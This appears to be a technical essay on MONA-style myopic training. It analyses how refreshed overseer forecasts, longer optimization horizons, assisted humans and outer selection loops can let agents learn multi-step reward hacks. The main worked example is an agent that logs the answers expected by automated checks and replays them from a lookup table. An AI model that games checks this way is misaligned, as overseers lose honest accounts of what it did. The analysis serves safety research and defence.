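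Forecasts about long plans are especially sensitive to small changes in skill. If the rewrite takes 20 decisions and any mistake ruins it, raising the agent's accuracy on each decision from about 95.5% to 99.5% more than doubles the value of starting. A test of single decisions might barely detect that improvement. Feedback relative to the agent's usual behavior, which COACH assumes, can go out of date because both the action's value and the baseline change.

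Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained an agent on forecasts of its own success. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter language model that played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury collected 10,000 runs of the current agent, trained a second model on the results to predict Q^π, and trained the agent to prefer actions with higher predictions. In one experiment, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while its predicted score kept rising.

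Such a fall can happen because the agent has drifted too far from the runs the forecasts were based on, or because there were too few runs. Choudhury tried to control for drift, so a lack of data may explain much of the fall here. Several forecasters trained on different parts of the data all gave rising scores, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

A forecaster for an earlier version of the agent can still be useful. After the first round of training, Choudhury let the agent propose 16 responses at each turn and choose the one rated highest by the forecaster for its previous version. The agent's success rate rose from 73.9% to 84.3%.

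To train the agent further, Choudhury repeated the cycle with new runs and a new forecaster. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes updating the reward model after every round as a way to address reward hacking. This makes sense when the agent is exploiting errors in an old forecast. But if measured reward differs from intended reward, an accurate new forecast can create a different problem.

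### How refreshed forecasts bring back multi-step hacks

Consider another pipeline job, again with invented numbers, that has exactly three steps. At each step the agent can work honestly or take the next step of a hack:

1. Switch on detailed logging, which records the answers that the automated checks expect.
2. Turn the log into a lookup table.
3. Return answers from the table instead of processing the records.

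Returning answers from the table always passes the checks. Working honestly throughout passes 75% of the time, and each preparatory step lowers that chance by 5 percentage points because it wastes time. At first, the agent always works honestly.

In each round, the overseer forecasts the measured success of the agent as it was when the round began. The agent then learns to take the highest-scoring action in every situation. The table shows the forecasts, with the hack in bold wherever it scores higher than honest work.

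| Situation | Honest work | Next step of the hack, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and table are ready | 0.65 | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Only the log is ready | 0.70 | 0.65 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Start of the job | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **1.00** |

In round 1, using the table is the only step of the hack that beats honest work, because it is rewarded immediately. The agent learns to use a table whenever it has one. The round 2 forecast is based on this new behavior, so building a table becomes worthwhile once a log exists. By round 3, the forecast also includes building the table, so the agent learns to switch on the logging at the start of the job. The agent has then learned the whole hack, even though no update used a later reward.

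Alternating between updating the forecast and retraining the agent on it is policy iteration. Each round makes the agent's choices optimal for measured reward one step further back from the end of the task, so a task with T steps needs at most T rounds to reach the best policy for that reward. If the overseer instead refreshes the forecast before every small update to the agent, each update matches ordinary training on average, by the policy gradient identity.

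The guarantee of reaching the best policy depends on exact forecasts, but the agent could learn this hack even from inexact ones. Each step of the hack leads by at least 0.25 in the round where it first wins, so the agent would still learn it if every forecast were off by as much as 0.12. Errors could even make the agent learn the hack sooner. In round 1, logging trails honest work by only 0.05 at the start of the job, so opposite errors of 0.03 in the two forecasts could put logging ahead.

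The agent also has to train in the relevant situations, and an honest agent never has a lookup table, so it gets no practice at using one. If it tried each preparatory step by chance 1% of the time, it would have both the log and the table in one job out of 10,000. But other jobs might begin with a suitable table that an engineer had left behind. The agent could learn to exploit the table there and then do the same in this job.

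Finally, the overseer has to credit the payoff. If they recognize that using the table is cheating and rate it low enough, the later rounds have no value to pass back. They could also refuse to credit a table for the cheating it makes possible. The agent would then cheat if it found a table, but it would have no reason to build one. To prevent the full plan, the overseer only needs to recognize one essential step. MONA's designers are concerned with hacks in which nobody would recognize any such step.

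If the overseer's forecasts assume that a human with a fixed policy will continue the work, the process stops after one round. Suppose the human would always work honestly, and as well as the agent did at the start. The forecasts then keep their round 1 values however many times the overseer repeats them. The agent learns to use a table but never to build one, which is consistent with the single round of improvement in Theorem C.4.

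Choudhury's three rounds were also policy iteration, with forecasts based on actual runs. They show that refreshing the forecasts can improve an agent, but they provide little evidence about how quickly a hack would develop, because the outcome reward was success at the task. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath reports an experiment in which the overseer makes a new prediction of the current agent's behavior after each round.

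Camera Dropbox would suit such a test because researchers can calculate its values exactly. They could recalculate approval after each round from the agent's current policy and the observed reward, instead of taking it from a fixed honest policy. Because a run lasts at most 50 steps, policy iteration should bring back the camera-blocking hack within 50 rounds. Researchers could also add errors to the forecasts to see how inaccurate they have to be to prevent the hack.

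### Looking several steps ahead

The optimization horizon M can also extend an agent's foresight. In the M-step variant of MONA, approval covers only what comes after the first M steps. Without discounting, the agent chooses an action to maximize

E[ r^I₁ + r^I₂ + … + r^I_M + r^A ]

(The MONA paper's formula includes one more reward, but the paper treats M = 1 as ordinary MONA.) M gives full weight to rewards within the horizon and none to those beyond it, whereas a discount rate gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

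Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the agent indirectly. If M = 2, the agent's first action is trained on the rewards for steps 1 and 2, and its second on the rewards for steps 2 and 3. The reward for step 3 therefore shapes what the agent does at step 2, which changes the rewards used to train its first action. Farquhar and colleagues call this a "complicated coupling" and say its effects are hard to predict, but they think it is probably more benign than optimizing the later rewards directly.

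In the lookup-table example, the coupling happens to discourage the hack. Suppose M = 2 and the approval assumes that the honest human continues. Once a log exists, both building the table and using it fall within the horizon, so the agent learns to do both. At the start of the job, the payoff is still beyond the horizon, but the agent will now follow logging with building a table instead of honest work. The human would then succeed 65% of the time instead of 70%, so logging scores lower. If the human might use the table without realizing that this was cheating, the same coupling could raise logging's score.

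When the overseer also refreshes forecasts about the current agent, R rounds with horizon M can produce a hack of up to M × R steps, assuming exact forecasts and training in every situation. The lookup-table hack takes three rounds with M = 1, two with M = 2, and one with M = 3. A short horizon therefore gives limited protection if the overseer refreshes the forecasts many times.

### Self-confirming forecasts and oscillation

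Policy iteration never makes the agent worse by the measure it uses if the forecasts are exact and the agent can choose separately in each situation. This guarantee can fail when a single habit governs many steps, because training one step then changes the others, including the steps the forecast assumed would follow.

Suppose the pipeline agent can write dates with either the day or the month first. Later steps read the files using the agent's usual convention and don't check how an earlier step wrote them. The job succeeds with probability 0.9 if the conventions match and 0.1 if they don't. If the overseer expects later steps to put the day first with probability p, the forecasts are

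- day first: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p
- month first: 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

With p = 0.55, putting the day first scores 0.54 and putting the month first scores 0.46. Training strengthens the day-first habit, and the next forecast reflects that. When p reaches 0.8, the scores are 0.74 and 0.26. Eventually the agent always puts the day first, and the forecast of 0.9 is correct. But if the overseer had started with p = 0.45, training would have led to the month-first convention, and the final forecasts would have been just as accurate.

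The overseer therefore can't use the forecast's accuracy to judge whether the agent has learned the better convention. Suppose the month-first format would succeed 95% of the time if every step used it. An agent that always puts the day first still gets only 0.1 for changing one step, so it stays with the worse format. The same effect can keep an agent from adopting a private code, because it may never benefit from starting to use the code if the overseer expects later steps to use readable notes. The agent no longer gets stuck if later steps can check which format an earlier step used, because it can then learn to match either one.

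Retraining an agent on a forecast can also make that forecast wrong. Suppose the agent can run a slow check for damaged records at each step or skip it, and again has the same habit at every step.

| This step | Later steps include the check | Later steps skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the check | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| Skips it | **0.95** | 0.60 |

If the overseer expects later steps to include the check, the agent learns to skip it. After the forecast is refreshed, the overseer expects later steps to skip the check, and the agent learns to include it again. If each round trains the agent all the way to the higher-scoring choice, it will switch back and forth forever. The two choices score the same when later steps include the check with probability 6/7 (about 86%). Small updates with frequent refreshes can bring the agent close to that probability, while larger changes between refreshes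 cause wider swings.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose rewards can depend on their policies. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone has already acted on a prediction of your choice. An overseer creates a similar situation by scoring an action based on a prediction of the agent's habits.

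A policy is ratifiable if its own actions score highest when the forecasts assume that policy. The date example has a ratifiable policy for each convention, and in the checking example the balanced policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that learning sometimes can't converge to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that, as another consequence of their work, agents that learn by estimating action values can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, even if it would be the best one.

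### Choosing when to refresh

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep the continuation fixed. The overseer can assume the same human throughout or keep using the first snapshot of the agent. The forecast then misses some of the agent's new abilities, good and bad. The table compares the options when the agent improves at rewrites during the first round and may also learn the lookup-table hack.

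| Continuation | Forecast for the rewrite after the agent improves | When logging first scores above honest work |
|---|---|---|
| The same human throughout | 0.30 | Never |
| First snapshot of the agent, never refreshed | 0.40 | Never |
| Snapshot refreshed once | 0.90 after the refresh | Never |
| Snapshot refreshed repeatedly | 0.90 after the first refresh | After the second refresh |
| Current agent at every update | 0.90 as soon as it improves | As soon as the agent is likely enough to finish the hack |

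A single refresh captures the improvement at rewrites without encouraging the agent to start the hack, because the agent needs only one refresh to get credit for a new skill but two to learn the hack backward from its last step. A single refresh would also fail to encourage an honest plan with the same three-step structure. The limit assumes that the agent starts out knowing no part of the hack. If the original language model already knew how to exploit a lookup table, the agent would need one refresh instead of two.

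Designers can combine fixed and current information. The prover method of Setlur and colleagues, a baseline in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), would do this if the prover were frozen. Training the agent would then change only the part of each score that comes from the current policy. But that part still creates its own incentives, so the method does not fully replace a fixed continuation.

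Choudhury penalized each new version of the agent for moving too far from the previous one, whose runs had trained the forecaster. This keeps forecasts useful for longer between refreshes, but it doesn't prevent a hack from developing over several rounds, because each new version becomes the next starting point.

If each forecast records which version of the agent it assumes, a training program could discard labels that are too old or learn how the value of a step changes from one version to the next. Without the version number, a program that found forecasts of 0.40 and 0.90 for the same rewrite might average them to 0.65, which is wrong for both versions. Recording the version doesn't update the label, though, and the overseer still has to decide whether training should use the newer value.

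The overseer could also tell the forecaster exactly which version of the agent will act next and provide recent examples of its work. This is the best way to keep forecasts about the current agent up to date. But if the forecaster predicts measured reward, it is also the quickest way to restore the incentives of ordinary training, because the score for a preparatory step rises as soon as the agent learns to exploit that step.

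Refreshing on a schedule at least gives the overseer time to ask why a forecast has changed. If the value of building a lookup table jumps from 0.65 to 1.00 while the human's chance of success stays the same, the overseer should find out what the agent now does with the table. The rewrite would show the same pattern for a legitimate reason, so the overseer can't reject every large increase.

### When the human changes too

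A human continuation also changes as the agent is retrained if the person gets better with AI assistance. Suppose the honest human from the lookup-table example gets an assistant based on the latest version of the agent. The assistant suggests each remaining step of the hack, and the human, who doesn't recognize the plan, accepts each suggestion with probability q. Once the human rejects a suggestion, they work honestly from then on.

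If a table is ready, the assisted human succeeds with probability 0.65 + 0.35q. Building a table therefore beats honest work, which succeeds with probability 0.70, once q is above about 14%. Switching on the logging at the start of the job benefits the agent only if the human accepts two suggestions in a row, so it beats honest work only when q is above about 46%. Each additional suggestion gives the human another chance to stop the hack, but the hack can still return if the assistant becomes more persuasive.

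The overseer can limit this by specifying both the person and the tools in the forecast, such as an engineer using a particular frozen assistant. Updating the assistant then counts as a refresh, with the same benefits and risks as updating a snapshot of the agent. The forecast also changes if the engineer becomes more skilled without the agent's help, but it doesn't automatically include the agent's new hacks.

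### Outer training loops

Even if the overseer never refreshes a forecast, the process around a myopic agent can reward it for later results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that affect the data or situations they will face later, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist. Myopic training can hide the incentive to shape future situations, but an outer loop that trains or selects the learners can reveal it.

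Their main example of an outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner can be completely myopic even though the outer loop favors learners that benefit from their own earlier actions.

In one test, an agent repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

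| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time and earn −0.5 per step, while an agent that also maximizes future reward should cooperate and earn 0. Krueger and colleagues wanted to see whether agents with a discount rate of 0 would keep defecting.

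Without an outer loop, agents trained by a basic policy gradient method almost always defected. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. The result was similar for a prediction model that could make a later prediction easier by giving a worse answer now. The model did not do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

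The outer loop's longer time horizon is part of the explanation. With a policy gradient method as the outer loop, agents learned to cooperate only if the method summed rewards over more than one step. But population-based training encouraged cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher current reward than a habitual defector.

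The same correlation can mislead a myopic agent that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount rate of 0, estimating each action's value as the average reward that followed it. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. It can therefore credit its current cooperation with reward that came from its earlier cooperation. From a starting history chosen to make this possible, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The behavior persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

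Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations became more likely to return. The recommender was scored only on predicting clicks, but changes in its audience could make clicks easier to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same accuracy, it caused larger changes than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

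Routine development choices can add an outer loop to a MONA project. Suppose designers train 100 agents with different settings and keep the one whose pipelines pass the most automated checks. If each agent has a 1% chance of picking up the lookup-table hack by accident, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have it. An agent with the hack will probably be the one they keep, even though no update rewarded the hack for its later payoff. Repeatedly changing the overseer's instructions to improve the final pass rate can have a similar effect.

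Farquhar and colleagues say they chose settings that worked for both MONA and ordinary training but did not tune them to a specific quantity. If designers need to choose between MONA agents, selecting by measured reward alone gives later rewards another way to influence the agent. They can reduce this risk by inspecting the finished work or using reliable tests that had no part in training.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment at every step. If a learner improves its next situation, another learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, swapping made agents behave almost like those without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping also prevented Q-learning agents from learning to cooperate. In the news simulation, it did not significantly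 reduce the changes to users, and it made learning harder without population-based training. The researchers think swapping was unsuitable there because the copies had developed different audiences and needed different recommendations.

For the pipeline, designers could score each agent partly on how well it finishes jobs that other agents started. An agent would then gain less from a scaffold that only it could use. But if all the agents had learned the same private conventions, each could still exploit another's scaffold.
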